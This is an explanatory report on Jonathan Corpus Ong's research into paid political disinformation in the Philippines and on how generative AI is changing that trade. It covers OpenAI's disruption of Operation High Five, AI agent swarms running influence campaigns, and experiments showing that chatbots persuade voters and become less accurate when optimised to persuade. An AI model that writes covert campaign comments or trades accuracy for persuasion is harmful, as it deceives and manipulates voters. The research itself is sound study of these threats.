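# Jonathan Corpus Ong on generative AI, disinformation campaigns and elections

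## Who produces political disinformation, according to Ong's research?

Jonathan Corpus Ong is a professor of global digital media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and founding director of its GloTech Lab. He studies the people who earn money from political disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose, usually for political or commercial gain. Most of his research concerns the Philippines, and most of it predates generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request.

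In *The Political Trolling Industry in Duterte's Philippines*, Ong argues that political disinformation in the Philippines is much older than Rodrigo Duterte and grew mainly out of political consulting, a routine sideline of the country's advertising industry. Duterte was elected president in May 2016 after a campaign that ran largely on social media, and much of the commentary blamed the disinformation on him, his bloggers and a mob of online supporters. The Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election followed that year, and a Facebook executive later called the Philippines "patient zero" in a global misinformation epidemic.

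To make that case, he uses production studies, an approach in media research that examines media through the working conditions, motives and routines of the people who make them. For disinformation, this means asking the people behind the posts how they came to the job, what they get out of it and how they justify it to themselves.

Ong and Jason Vincent Cabañes, a communication scholar at De La Salle University in Manila, did the main fieldwork between December 2016 and December 2017 and published the results in 2018 as *Architects of Networked Disinformation*. They set out to find "digital sweatshops" in which Filipino freelancers turned out propaganda, perhaps for foreign clients. They found no evidence of these, but they did find a professional hierarchy serving local politicians. They interviewed 20 people: six advertising and public relations strategists, five anonymous influencers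 and nine fake account operators. They also followed more than 20 public Facebook groups, Facebook pages and Twitter accounts, some for Duterte and some against him.

The study has gaps, several of which the two researchers acknowledge. Their informants withheld details of how campaigns were financed. Some gay and transgender workers talked informally but refused an interview, presumably for fear of exposure. The researchers had also not yet formally interviewed two groups at the bottom of the trade, freelancers paid by the day and operators in offices that resemble call centres.

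### The three tiers of a campaign team

Ong and Cabañes (2019), in *When Disinformation Studies Meets Production Studies*, use the term "networked disinformation" for a politician's campaign that passes down a hierarchy of loosely connected people who work project by project and mostly hold other jobs.

Strategists run the campaign. Most hold senior posts at "boutique" agencies, small local firms that handle consumer brands, and work for politicians on the side. A strategist agrees on an objective with the client, such as winning an election, surviving a scandal or promoting a bill, then writes the core messages, chooses the platforms and recruits the team. The techniques come from marketing consumer products such as shampoo and soft drinks, and one strategist, Grace, had developed hers for a telecom brand. In "trending", a group of influencers posts the same hashtag, each in a different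 style, until it climbs Twitter's rankings. In what the researchers call "signal scrambling", the same influencers spread decoy hashtags that differ from a rival's by a character or so, which splits the rival's supporters and pushes the original down the rankings. Strategists thought bots were crude and easy to spot, and preferred to hire people who knew how Filipinos joke and argue online.

Politicians or their donors hire strategists project by project, and strategists who succeed can also get a government post. Strategists tended to describe the work as a game or a television plot. Grace compared herself to a character in *Game of Thrones* who secretly arranges a king's death. Rachel, a younger strategist, said she wanted to end her firm's practice of paying journalists to plant or remove stories, and presented online campaigning as a cleaner alternative.

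Influencers turn the plan into posts. Each runs several anonymous accounts, such as pages of jokes or inspirational quotes, with between 50,000 and two million followers. The followers do not know that some of the content is paid. By day the influencers work in programming, search engine optimisation or marketing. Their pay depends on reach and engagement, and the best performer gets extras such as a new iPhone, so teammates compete with one another. Corporate clients want positive messages and check tone and content, but political clients do neither, and one influencer told Ong and Cabañes that going on the attack was therefore normal. Influencers justified the work as ordinary because they did the same for brands and politics was only one job among several.

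Fake account operators, the workers most people would call trolls, post under invented identities. They follow a script and a schedule, fill a quota of posts or comments, and like and share the influencers' posts. The aim is to make a candidate look popular and encourage real supporters to join in. Freelancers earn a day rate for meeting the quota, while junior employees in politicians' offices often get nothing beyond their salary. The operators gave mostly financial reasons for doing the work, and few of them, according to Ong, described it as fun.

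None of the 20 called themselves a troll or a producer of fake news. Strategists said they dealt in half-truths at worst. Influencers blamed unnamed others or the candidate's real fans. Politicians were even further removed, since they did not approve the posts or read reports afterwards, and strategists spared them the details by using euphemisms. Grace's budgets, for example, listed fake account operators as "digital support workers". Competition for engagement then pushed the content beyond what anyone had agreed. One team planned an attack on a politician, and an influencer's meme mocking the target's dark skin went viral. The strategist complained that her people had "gone too far", though Ong and Cabañes suspected she minded mainly because the attack had nearly won the target sympathy. Everyone involved in such a case can say, with some truth, that they never ordered the post that went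 out. The interviews are good evidence of these excuses, because the study set out partly to record them. Ong and Cabañes do not accept the excuses, and they assign the most responsibility to the strategists and their clients.

### Four work models

The advertising hierarchy is one of several ways to organise the work. In *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory*, a report for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, Ong and Cabañes (2019) describe four models and place them on a spectrum from political to commercial motives. Campaigns can combine the models.

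The two researchers most often saw the in-house staff model, in which a politician's chief of staff runs a few fake accounts and expects junior office staff to do the same, without extra pay, as a condition of promotion. One of these juniors was Risa, a 26-year-old law student who had worked for a mayoral candidate in Metro Manila. Colleagues with "bikini troll" profiles collected 500 new Facebook friends, but Risa's account had 20, and the researchers suspected her of sabotaging it.

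In the advertising and PR model, the politician or a donor hires an outside strategist, who assembles the three tiers for that campaign. Aisa, a 29-year-old strategist, told the researchers that her firm never used fake news for its mayoral candidate, only "supplemental accounts". The researchers found that these were Facebook pages that posed as independent local news and spread manipulative memes in the candidate's favour.

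The clickbait model needs no political client, because the revenue comes from advertisements on web pages and social media. The example is Twinmark Media Enterprises, a Philippine company that may have earned as much as €7 million over four years. Its writers, often recent journalism graduates, made about €229 a month. Former employees told Ong and Cabañes that the firm began with celebrity gossip and tried politics as a commercial experiment around the 2016 election, when stories favourable to Duterte drew far more clicks than stories about his rivals. Twinmark paid the pro-Duterte blogger Mocha Uson and other celebrities to share its links, although observers had suspected that Uson or the government was paying Twinmark. The firm began pitching its services to politicians only later in 2016. Facebook shut down 220 Twinmark pages just before the 2019 election season, under rules against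 spam and misrepresentation.

Ong and Cabañes's evidence for the state-sponsored model is second-hand, taken from investigations by the Philippine news organisations Rappler and Vera Files. In this model, a government communications chief directs the messages, influencers and fans spread them, and official pressure reinforces them. Under Duterte, for instance, the government barred individual journalists and outlets from official functions while supporters harassed critics online.

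The Twinmark case is the best evidence for Ong's view that people can produce partisan disinformation for money, without orders from a party, but it does not show that such orders were rare. Ong and Cabañes did not observe the presidential operation from the inside, so they cannot determine from their interviews how much of the disinformation came from the state and how much from the market.

### The 2019 and 2022 elections

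Ong studied disinformation again in the May 2019 midterm elections, with Ross Tapsell of the Australian National University and Nicole Curato of the University of Canberra. According to BuzzFeed News, they monitored social media and interviewed roughly 20 consultants and digital workers. Their summary in New Mandala, *The changing face of fake news*, reports a shift from online celebrities with millions of followers to micro-influencers, who have smaller, more trusting audiences and slip political messages in among gym selfies and travel pictures. Many micro-influencers deleted these posts after the campaign, which made the spending harder to trace. Partisan material also moved into closed Facebook groups, including one for Filipinos who believe the earth is flat. Digital work had become a standard part of campaigns down to village level.

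The study also found these tactics outside Duterte's camp. During a televised senatorial debate, someone used a fake account to plant a well-framed question for an opposition candidate to answer. In a UMass Amherst release, Ong called the trade "a growing industry that's financially lucrative and totally unregulated", and Tapsell said clients benefit from a rule that requires Philippine politicians to approve their television advertisements but not social media content.

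When Ong's team studied the 2022 presidential election, won by Ferdinand Marcos Jr., son of the late dictator, it adopted the term "influence operation", meaning a coordinated and at least partly hidden effort to shape what people think about a person or issue. In *From Disinformation to Influence Operations*, a report that Ong co-wrote, Fallorina, Lanuza and colleagues (2023) argue that single false claims had come to matter less than long-running stories that confirm what a candidate's fans already feel. The team also found new kinds of producer. "Knowledge influencers", some of them credentialed academics, gave expert-sounding defences of politicians' positions and cast doubt on historians, pollsters and fact-checkers. A sitting senator openly used her official accounts to release professionally made comedy sketches that mocked the opposition as out of touch. Hired strategists with fake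 accounts were still at work in 2022, but they were now only one of many suppliers.

Researchers have since studied commercial disinformation in other countries under the name disinformation-for-hire, meaning its sale as a service by consultants, agencies, influencers and freelance workers. Ong and the Brazilian media scholar Rafael Grohmann edited a special issue of the journal *Social Media + Society* on it in 2024. According to UMass Amherst's *Prof. Ong publishes new introduction to journal*, their introduction treats the work as everyday digital labour that thrives in the grey area between formal and informal, and legal and illegal, business. The 2021 call for papers, DigiLabour's *CfP Disinformation-for-Hire and Click Farming around the World*, mentions paid troll armies that serve states, analytics firms that sell their tools to politicians, and platform workers who make memes for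 clients overseas. The editors also asked for research on brokers, the go-betweens who make the business look respectable and give buyers plausible deniability.

Such a wide category creates problems. In *Three Critiques of Disinformation (For-Hire) Scholarship*, Harsin (2024) objects that researchers in the field define disinformation in contradictory ways. Some cases in Ong's own material are hard to classify. One strategist was proud of a YouTube series that rewrote the history of a political dynasty from "truths, but slightly fudged". Twinmark's staff seem to have cared little whether a headline was true, as long as people clicked. A definition based on intent to mislead fits the YouTube series better than it fits Twinmark.

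### What interviews with producers can and cannot establish

Ong's background helped him gain access to the industry. He began in advertising and media, according to PhilSTAR Life's *The truth about upholding “truth” in the disinformation age*, and he and Cabañes found their first strategists through personal contacts in the industry. Those strategists then introduced the researchers to their subordinates. This gave the researchers access to routines, pay arrangements and private doubts that an outsider could hardly have had. It also shaped the result, because a study that starts with advertising executives and follows their referrals is likely to find advertising executives at the top of the industry.

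Interviewees also had reasons not to be entirely truthful. Ong and Cabañes thought that many strategists wanted recognition from professors with foreign degrees, and people who sell influence for a living have an interest in exaggerating it. The 2021 call for papers raises the same worry about "whistleblowers as unreliable narrators". The two researchers could partly check what they were told, because some participants showed them fake accounts, and even shared the passwords, so they could compare what people said with what they had posted. Such a comparison revealed Aisa's "supplemental accounts". Outsiders cannot repeat the check because the researchers promised anonymity and withheld account names.

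The interviews provide almost no evidence of how this work affects voters. Grace could tell a prospective client to go online at six in the evening and watch her hashtag rise, which shows that she could influence a ranking. Finding out whether the campaign changed any votes would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, and Ong's studies do not include that comparison. Share and view counts are not a substitute for it. In 2016 a pro-Marcos Facebook page attacked Vice President Leni Robredo in a post that drew more than 28,000 shares and over a million views, but nobody can tell from those figures how many of the sharers were operators at work or how many viewers already disliked her. Ong and his co-authors acknowledge in New Mandala that digital operations do not decide elections by themselves and have not replaced "guns, goons, and gold".

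Ong and Cabañes see the closest match to the Philippines in India, where advertising executives also moonlight as political consultants, and think their account can apply broadly to Western democracies in which image consultants shape politics. They base this on resemblance, not on fieldwork in those countries. Other research has found quite different workplaces. Ayeb and Bonini (2024), in *It Was Very Hard for Me to Keep Doing That Job*, took the same production studies approach to Tunisia, Egypt and Iraq and interviewed eight troll farm workers. They describe intense shifts under close surveillance and without legal contracts, whereas the Manila influencers recalled with pride a campaign run from a five-star hotel suite. The state also plays a larger role in some places. In a comparison of Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand for NATO StratCom COE, the Riga centre that published the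 four work models, Ong and Tapsell found state actors and legislators directly responsible for producing disinformation.

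## Which parts of this work does generative AI change?

Ong has said very little about how disinformation workers use generative AI, and none of his statements found so far describes an agency, an influencer or a fake account operator using it. The closest is a passage in *The Global Majority Has its Own Counter-Disinformation Agenda* (2025), an essay he wrote with Dean Jackson for MediaWell. They argue that big technology companies contribute to disinformation but should not distract from its other causes, and add that this "extends easily to emerging concerns about artificial intelligence". They are discussing where people should direct their attention, and do not predict in the passage whose jobs AI will change.

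Ong's earlier studies suggest an answer. If political disinformation is a service that agencies sell to politicians, software that writes text should make one part of that service cheaper but leave the buyers, the sellers and their motives much the same. This is an inference from his work on the elections of 2016 to 2022 rather than a prediction of his own. The Philippine midterm elections of May 2025 allow a first test, because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a group of users producing political comments with the chatbot and linked them to a local marketing firm.

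### Operation High Five

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the case. The users wrote in English and Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English. OpenAI connected their activity to Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing company, and called the operation "High Five" because of its five TikTok channels, many emojis and generally cheerful tone.

The users first asked ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about Philippine politics, especially those involving President Marcos, and to suggest themes for replies. They then asked for comments on each theme in bulk, usually of ten words or fewer. They also had ChatGPT draft sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation, which OpenAI thinks they meant for a current client and perhaps for future ones. A minority of the text was ordinary commercial marketing, which would fit a PR firm with several clients.

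The five TikTok channels started posting in mid-February 2025. Cabalza (2025) points out in *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* that this was the start of the campaign period. All five posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts added the ChatGPT comments underneath. These accounts posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had ten followers at most. On Facebook, accounts that mostly had no friends commented on reports by mainstream news outlets. The comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte, his running mate in 2022, and some called her "Princess Fiona", apparently after the ogre princess in the *Shrek* films.

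The operation posted thousands of comments. Of those that OpenAI found online, most drew no replies, likes or shares, and none drew more than single digits. The users wrote in their prompts that they aimed to flood Facebook comment sections, but they posted only several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos drew from under 100 to over a million views. OpenAI advises caution with those figures because so much of the commenting was fake. It put the operation in the second of six categories on a scale of impact, which covers campaigns that are active on several platforms but show little sign of real people passing the content on.

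In Carnegie Council's *Fake News in the Philippines, with Jonathan Corpus Ong* (2018), Ong said the operators' purpose was to "open up the discussion for other real supporters". High Five's comments did little to achieve this. That looks like a failure, but nobody has measured how often comments by paid humans succeed, so there is no baseline for comparison. The users evidently found the tool useful, since OpenAI believes they tried several times to return after the ban.

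Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when Cabalza published on 10 June 2025, and its website and social media pages later went offline. OpenAI named no client and did not explain publicly how it connected the accounts to the firm. Manila Bulletin's *'Wala kaming binabayaran'* (2025) reports that in August the presidential communications secretary, Dave Gomez, told a House committee that his office does not hire vloggers or social media "reactors" to make Marcos look good. His denial was general and did not address High Five. It is still not known whether a politician, a donor or anyone else paid for the campaign.

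### What the model did and what it left to others

Set against the three tiers of a Manila advertising team, High Five looks like this:

| Task | Manila teams, 2016–17 | High Five, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the client | Strategist | People, with pitches that ChatGPT drafted |
| Choosing themes | Strategist | ChatGPT suggested them after analysing posts |
| Reaching an audience | Influencers with 50,000 to two million followers | Five TikTok channels with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each |
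| Writing comments | Fake account operators, from a script | ChatGPT, in bulk |
| Running accounts and posting | Fake account operators | People or other software, outside ChatGPT |
| Showing results | Strategist, for instance by pointing to a rising hashtag | ChatGPT drafted statistical analyses |

Fake account operators lost the most work to generative AI, because a model can quickly write their quota of comments, all slightly different. But a person or program still had to open the accounts and put the comments under the right posts. OpenAI could not see those steps because they happened outside ChatGPT.

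Another operation in the same OpenAI report shows this labour more clearly. Its users, probably in China, had ChatGPT write comments and an internal performance review of their campaign. The review listed account maintenance among their duties, starting with logging into each account and checking its activity. They generated 220 comments to go with a video smearing a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199 comments. A model can therefore fill most of a comment section that real people have ignored. Under a popular news report like ABS-CBN's, the same kind of output is hard to notice among everyone else's comments.

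The model did some research and paperwork for strategists. It could suggest a theme for a reply, but people had already decided to promote Marcos, attack Duterte and use TikTok and Facebook. The statistics are a small novelty, because a client who receives written figures on a covert campaign gives up some of the deniability that the Manila politicians kept by not reading reports. OpenAI does not know whether any client received them.

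The influencers contribute an audience that already trusts them, and ChatGPT provided nothing equivalent for High Five. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether a person or other software made the videos on the five channels.

One reason the Manila strategists preferred people to bots was local humour, and it is harder to say whether generative AI changes that part of the work. ChatGPT could handle Taglish, but the "Princess Fiona" joke was not new. *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse* (Beltran, 2025) reports that memes of Duterte as the ogre princess had circulated for years. It is unclear whether a user typed the nickname into a prompt or the model picked it up from the posts it analysed. Either way, Filipinos had invented the joke and the operation reused it.

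### Campaign structures in the 2025 midterms

One firm's use of ChatGPT may not be typical. The Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, by the journalist Regine Cabato, covers the election more widely and finds that the structures of political influence stayed "largely similar" to earlier elections. Influencer pages still passed down messages, which troll accounts and real supporters then spread.

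Cabato did notice that the work had become less skilled. In 2019 a troll farm employee told her that workers had to disguise their accounts with non-political posts and personalise their messages because platforms were cracking down. By 2025 she saw that campaigns were generic again, with many accounts pasting the same text. After the election, for example, accounts with Vietnamese names mocked Francis Pangilinan, an opposition candidate who had just won a Senate seat, for the way he ate soup on a food blog. She links the decline to weaker policing by the platforms. Meta, Facebook's owner, had announced that it would stop supporting fact-checking and had closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to trace posts. AI helped by varying the wording automatically and producing deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of real people or events.

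High Five fits this description well, with varied comments from accounts that nobody had tried to disguise. It also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of AI, because the model explains the varied comments, but lax enforcement may explain why the accounts were left undisguised. Cabato gives no formal method. She draws on her own reporting, platform disclosures and the work of fact-checkers, so "largely similar" is an informed judgement rather than a count. VERA Files' *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race* reports a similar pattern in content, with AI fakes increasing during the campaign but cheapfakes (misleading media made without AI) still dominating.

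*Chasing the Wind* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) offers closer observation, based on six months of fieldwork from October 2024 to March 2025. The team used what they call connective ethnography, which meant following the same political material online and offline, interviewing influencers, media workers and residents, and comparing field notes every day. They describe the use of generative AI as "nascent" but growing. Before the campaign, it mostly meant cartoon-like greetings from politicians. During the campaign, they saw more coordinated attacks on particular camps, and then larger operations between the main national factions.

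The organisational changes they report have little to do with AI. In Laoag, a northern city long loyal to the Marcos family, local influencer groups had replaced advertising and PR firms. Vloggers formed collectives that manage sponsorships and campaign deals, share out jobs and help set prices. A shared regional identity lets them coordinate without formal contracts, and they can be paid in favours, cash or Facebook Stars, a kind of digital tip. In Cebu City, officials used publicly funded information pages to publish stories faster than the local press could. One page had more than 300,000 followers, and the city's former and current leaders fought over who owned it.

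Some of the influence in Cebu hardly depended on written content. The head of a motorcycle transport group and a former media worker who now leads a local community told the researchers that this influence relies on whispers and personal trust. Voters in the mountain districts relied more on local leaders' suggestions than on campaigns. Making comments cheaper to produce changes little for a campaigner who needs a village leader's endorsement.

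This is good evidence that campaigns kept their human networks, but weaker evidence about AI. The fieldwork ended before the vote and overlapped with only the first weeks of High Five's TikTok activity. Lanuza and colleagues wrote mainly about research methods and did not measure how much AI the campaigns used. They are also not independent of Ong, since Lanuza has written with him and the team uses his definition of influence operations. Even so, the Laoag case counts against any reading of Ong that puts advertising executives at the top of every campaign. The industry there had reorganised for local reasons, not because of new software.

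### Could AI agents replace the workers?

High Five used ChatGPT as a writing tool, but an AI agent does more than write. It is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading a thread, replying and adjusting its next message, without a person approving each step. If agents can keep up hundreds of believable personas, a handful of people could run an operation that used to need a hierarchy, and High Five would be a poor guide to later operations. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports a 2025 conference speech about "AI-first actors", who build their whole process around generative AI and sell content to companies, political groups and states.

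Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a system that collects social media data, profiles individual people, writes messages tailored to each of them and delivers those messages through realistic fake personas. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University drew attention to the documents in August 2025. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network. The documents are evidence of what the company designed and hoped to sell, but not of whether it would work. High Five also had impressive-sounding pitches, and its comments got almost no replies.

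Research on coordinated agents supports part of the objection. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues argue that groups of agents with lasting identities and memories could enter online communities and adapt to them with little human supervision. Orlando and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), a simulation of a social network in which some agents ran an influence campaign and others played ordinary users. Agents that merely knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as agents that discussed and voted on a plan. A Manila strategist needed skill to get a group of influencers to push one hashtag together, but the agents coordinated with very little instruction. The experiment cannot show whether such a team would win over real people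 or survive on a real platform, because its ordinary users were also software.

Recent reports still describe people working in these campaigns. According to PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025), a Philippine senator alleged in April 2025 that the Chinese embassy in Manila had hired InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a local PR firm. The company denied providing troll services. Reuters' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of elections* (2026) describes an October 2026 Taiwanese assessment that Beijing spreads its messages through troll networks and PR firms, and uses AI-generated videos alongside fake accounts and coordinated comments. Taiwan is an interested party, and its agency could be missing operations that don't need such firms. But if the assessment is right, a government with access to advanced AI still finds intermediaries worth using.

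AI agents could replace the workers at the bottom of the hierarchy and leave much of Ong's argument intact. Clients would still have to pay for the automated personas and strategists would still have to pick their targets, and these are the people Ong and Cabañes hold most responsible. Their description of the work would become less accurate, because software doesn't compete for bonuses as influencers do, and it is less likely to sabotage a fake account than a reluctant worker like Risa, the law student. Researchers would also have fewer workers to interview.

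Staffing records would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the two explanations. If a firm runs as many accounts as before with a tenth of the staff, and those accounts hold conversations with real users for months, the agents have replaced the operators. If the staff have moved from writing comments to maintaining accounts and checking the model's output, the hierarchy remains but its workers have different duties. Platforms could help by disclosing whether people or programs controlled the accounts they remove, and how long those accounts lasted.

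Little of this is public, and outsiders have trouble finding the operations. In *Disinformation had 'limited impact' on polls* (Chi, 2025), an analyst with the European Union's observer mission to the 2025 midterms said that troll farms were becoming harder to identify. OpenAI could describe High Five because the users wrote their material on its service. A firm that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no such record, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Interviews like those Ong and Cabañes did in 2017, but with agencies that have adopted AI, could reach some of the others.

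## Does Ong think the threat of AI to elections is exaggerated?

Ong thinks that researchers, funders and campaigners exaggerate the role of technology in disinformation, and he has extended this view to AI in a single sentence. He has not published an estimate of how much election content is AI-made or how many voters it sways. Most of his criticism dates from years when people blamed social media, so readers must judge how far it applies to AI.

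### Ong's case against technology-centred explanations

Ong and Jackson make the argument most fully in an essay for MediaWell, a website of the Social Science Research Council. They object to accounts that portray technology as all-powerful. Such accounts play down citizens' agency, because anyone who thinks a platform decided the election has little reason to ask voters why they chose as they did. These accounts also encourage contempt for the poor, since people usually imagine that "uneducated" voters are the easiest to manipulate. Activists and journalists who think this way alienate the public they want to help.

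Finally, Ong and Jackson argue that a focus on platforms leads donors to pay for fact-checking and media literacy, which technology companies often prefer. These remedies make individual voters responsible for spotting falsehoods, and people then blame the voters for their media habits.

In his interview with PhilSTAR Life, Ong rejected the stereotype of the "bobotante", a Filipino term that joins the words for "stupid" and "voter". He said "there's little evidence that disinformation is class-based". Campaigners tailor their stories to each community, he said, and middle-class people are susceptible to stories about security, for example. He called fact-checking the front line of defence, but wanted to combine it with research into why people believe what they do.

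The MediaWell essay draws on exchanges with 93 people who work in the field. They can speak well to how funders treat them, but their accounts cannot establish how easily voters are misled. A study of Kenya and Senegal by Madrid-Morales and colleagues, which Ong and the media scholar Joan Donovan published in a special section of a journal, gives the essay some support. Media professionals there often saw audiences as passive or gullible, while social media users described various ways of dealing with misinformation, some much more active than others. But the users were describing their own behavior, and people may overrate their own vigilance.

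Ong and Jackson extend their argument to AI in one sentence, adding only that "the sooner stakeholders internalize it, the better". They give no examples or evidence about AI, and do not say whether they mean deepfakes, chatbots or automated comments. A reader could fully agree with that sentence and still expect AI to make disinformation much worse.

### Ong and Donovan against "Pavlov's dogs"

In their introduction to the special section *True Costs of Misinformation*, Ong and Donovan (2025) reject the assumption that people who voted for strongmen were "technologically brainwashed" and had become "Pavlov's dogs" without free will. They call this assumption inaccurate and dehumanising, because it shuts voters out of the democratic conversation. They do not discuss generative AI.

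They also don't argue that misinformation is harmless. They open with the false story that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, which JD Vance and then Donald Trump repeated in September 2024. The city received at least 33 bomb threats in the following week, and schools closed. A rumour can do that kind of damage without changing anyone's vote. Another article in the special section, by Curato and Tomacruz, examines the rumour that the Marcos family would share its gold with Filipinos. Newsrooms debunked it, but it let supporters imagine being prosperous. Curato and Tomacruz take those hopes seriously, and they also think that such misinformation helped Marcos win in 2022.

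The "Pavlov's dogs" phrase comes from Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-founded Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Ong and Donovan cite an interview she gave in May 2022. About five weeks earlier, she had used the same image in her written statement to the US Senate (Ressa 2022, in *The Assault on Freedom of Expression*) to describe companies that collect personal data and use it to target people. But she applied it to everyone: "This is happening to you - to all of us around the world." She also said that Marcos was back "partly" because disinformation networks had rewritten history. The charge of contempt for poor or pro-Marcos voters does not fit that statement, but the charge that she denies people agency fits better, because a system that conditions everyone leaves people little freedom to choose.

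Ressa has reasons for her alarm. The Duterte government filed ten arrest warrants against her in little more than a year, and the hashtag #ArrestMariaRessa trended two years before her first arrest. When the US broadcaster PBS asked her in October 2023 whether "tech-enabled Armageddon" was hyperbole, she answered that she had lived through it. *Nobel laureate Maria Ressa on defending truth*, the interview by Bennett and Cuevas, also reports her argument that social media had exploited people's fear and anger and that language models looked set to exploit their loneliness. She does not reject the technology altogether. VOA reports that Rappler used ChatGPT to draft biographies of political candidates, which its staff then checked.

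Ressa's 2025 speech at the Vatican is closer to Ong's position than the Pavlov image suggests. In *Jubilee of the World of Communications*, Ressa (2025) called technology "the match that set the world's dry kindling on fire", and described divisions over gender and race that existed before anyone exploited them. Ong wants more attention paid to those existing divisions. Ressa also said that the goal of information warfare is to make people doubt everything until they cannot act. Experiments that measure whether a message changes someone's opinion do not test for this effect.

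### Is AI-made election content rare?

People who call the AI threat exaggerated can mean that AI content is rare, that it does not persuade anyone, or that AI is not the root cause of the problem. Ong mainly argues that AI is not the root cause. The three claims appear together, but the evidence for each is different.

The main international count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. Its researchers searched media reports on the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. They found uses of generative AI in 80% of the countries and classed 69% of the incidents as harmful. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* gives a total of 215 incidents, or an average of about four per country. India and the United States had 30 each, and some countries had one.

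IPIE presents these figures as evidence of widespread use, whereas CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, writes of "just 215" cases. Both descriptions are defensible, because an incident can be a clip seen by millions or by hardly anyone. CIVICUS also calls all 215 cases deepfake disinformation, although IPIE counted any reported political use, including outreach to voters. Countries with few reporters will tend to show few incidents. The most relevant figure for Ong's subject is the 6% of cases, or about 13, that involved paid commercial actors. The true share could be higher, since nobody could identify the source in 46% of cases.

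In other counts, the share of AI content depends heavily on what it is compared with. According to CIVICUS, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the 2024 elections. In the Philippines, VERA Files looked only at altered material and found a far higher share. Of 35 altered claims that a coalition of fact-checkers identified between 11 February and 10 May 2025, 11 probably used deepfake technology and 24 were cheapfakes. The deepfakes included an invented feud between President Marcos and Elon Musk. Probable deepfakes made up almost a third of the cases, which is not negligible, but 35 cases are too few to say much about the whole campaign.

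All these counts depend on someone noticing the content. Fact-checkers are likely to examine a fake video of a president, but they have little reason to examine a ten-word comment from an account with no friends. Operation High Five posted thousands of such comments, but it would probably appear only once in a database of incidents. The counts are therefore better evidence about deepfakes than about AI-written text.

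The figures are also becoming dated, since none extends to the US midterms of November 2026. They can't show that AI content is rare now, though it was reasonable to say after the 2024 elections that known deepfakes had been fewer than people feared. Hundreds of AI-generated videos circulated on X after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, and a former French ambassador to Israel shared one that falsely showed missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

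### Does AI-made content persuade people?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections, chiefly because political campaigns of any kind have trouble changing votes. They cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

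Simon and Altay also suggest that people fear AI partly because of the "third-person effect", the well-documented tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. This effect would also help explain the "bobotante" stereotype, which Ong criticises mainly on moral and political grounds.

Known influence operations have mostly performed poorly as well. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations that used AI. They found that AI had increased speed and scale but that quality and genuine engagement remained low. A Russia-linked operation called CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left AI prompts in the articles. A pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels collected 120 million views with little sign of interest from real users. The review could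 only cover operations that someone had caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. A French government agency judged that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, despite the low engagement with its posts.

IPIE's second study, a 2026 meta-analysis, concerns credibility. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises it as covering 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people found false AI-written text more credible than in earlier ones and were more sceptical of deepfakes and other visual fakes. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, IPIE scientists Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) conclude that the focus on deepfakes misses the bigger threat. They acknowledge that most of the experiments took place in controlled conditions in the United States and Western Europe, so the results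 may not apply to Facebook users in the Philippines. Believing a false statement about a candidate also doesn't necessarily change a person's vote.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the persuasiveness of chatbots more directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36% to 42% of their effect remained a month later.

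Their results bear on the disagreement between Ong and Ressa. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is evidence against the fear that AI will exploit each person's particular weaknesses. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, so participants seem to have responded to arguments. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The team also trained a reward model to choose the most persuasive of several replies, which allowed a small, freely available model to match an earlier version of GPT-4o in persuasiveness. A local agency of the kind Ong studies could afford such a model.

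*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Vargiu and Nai in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

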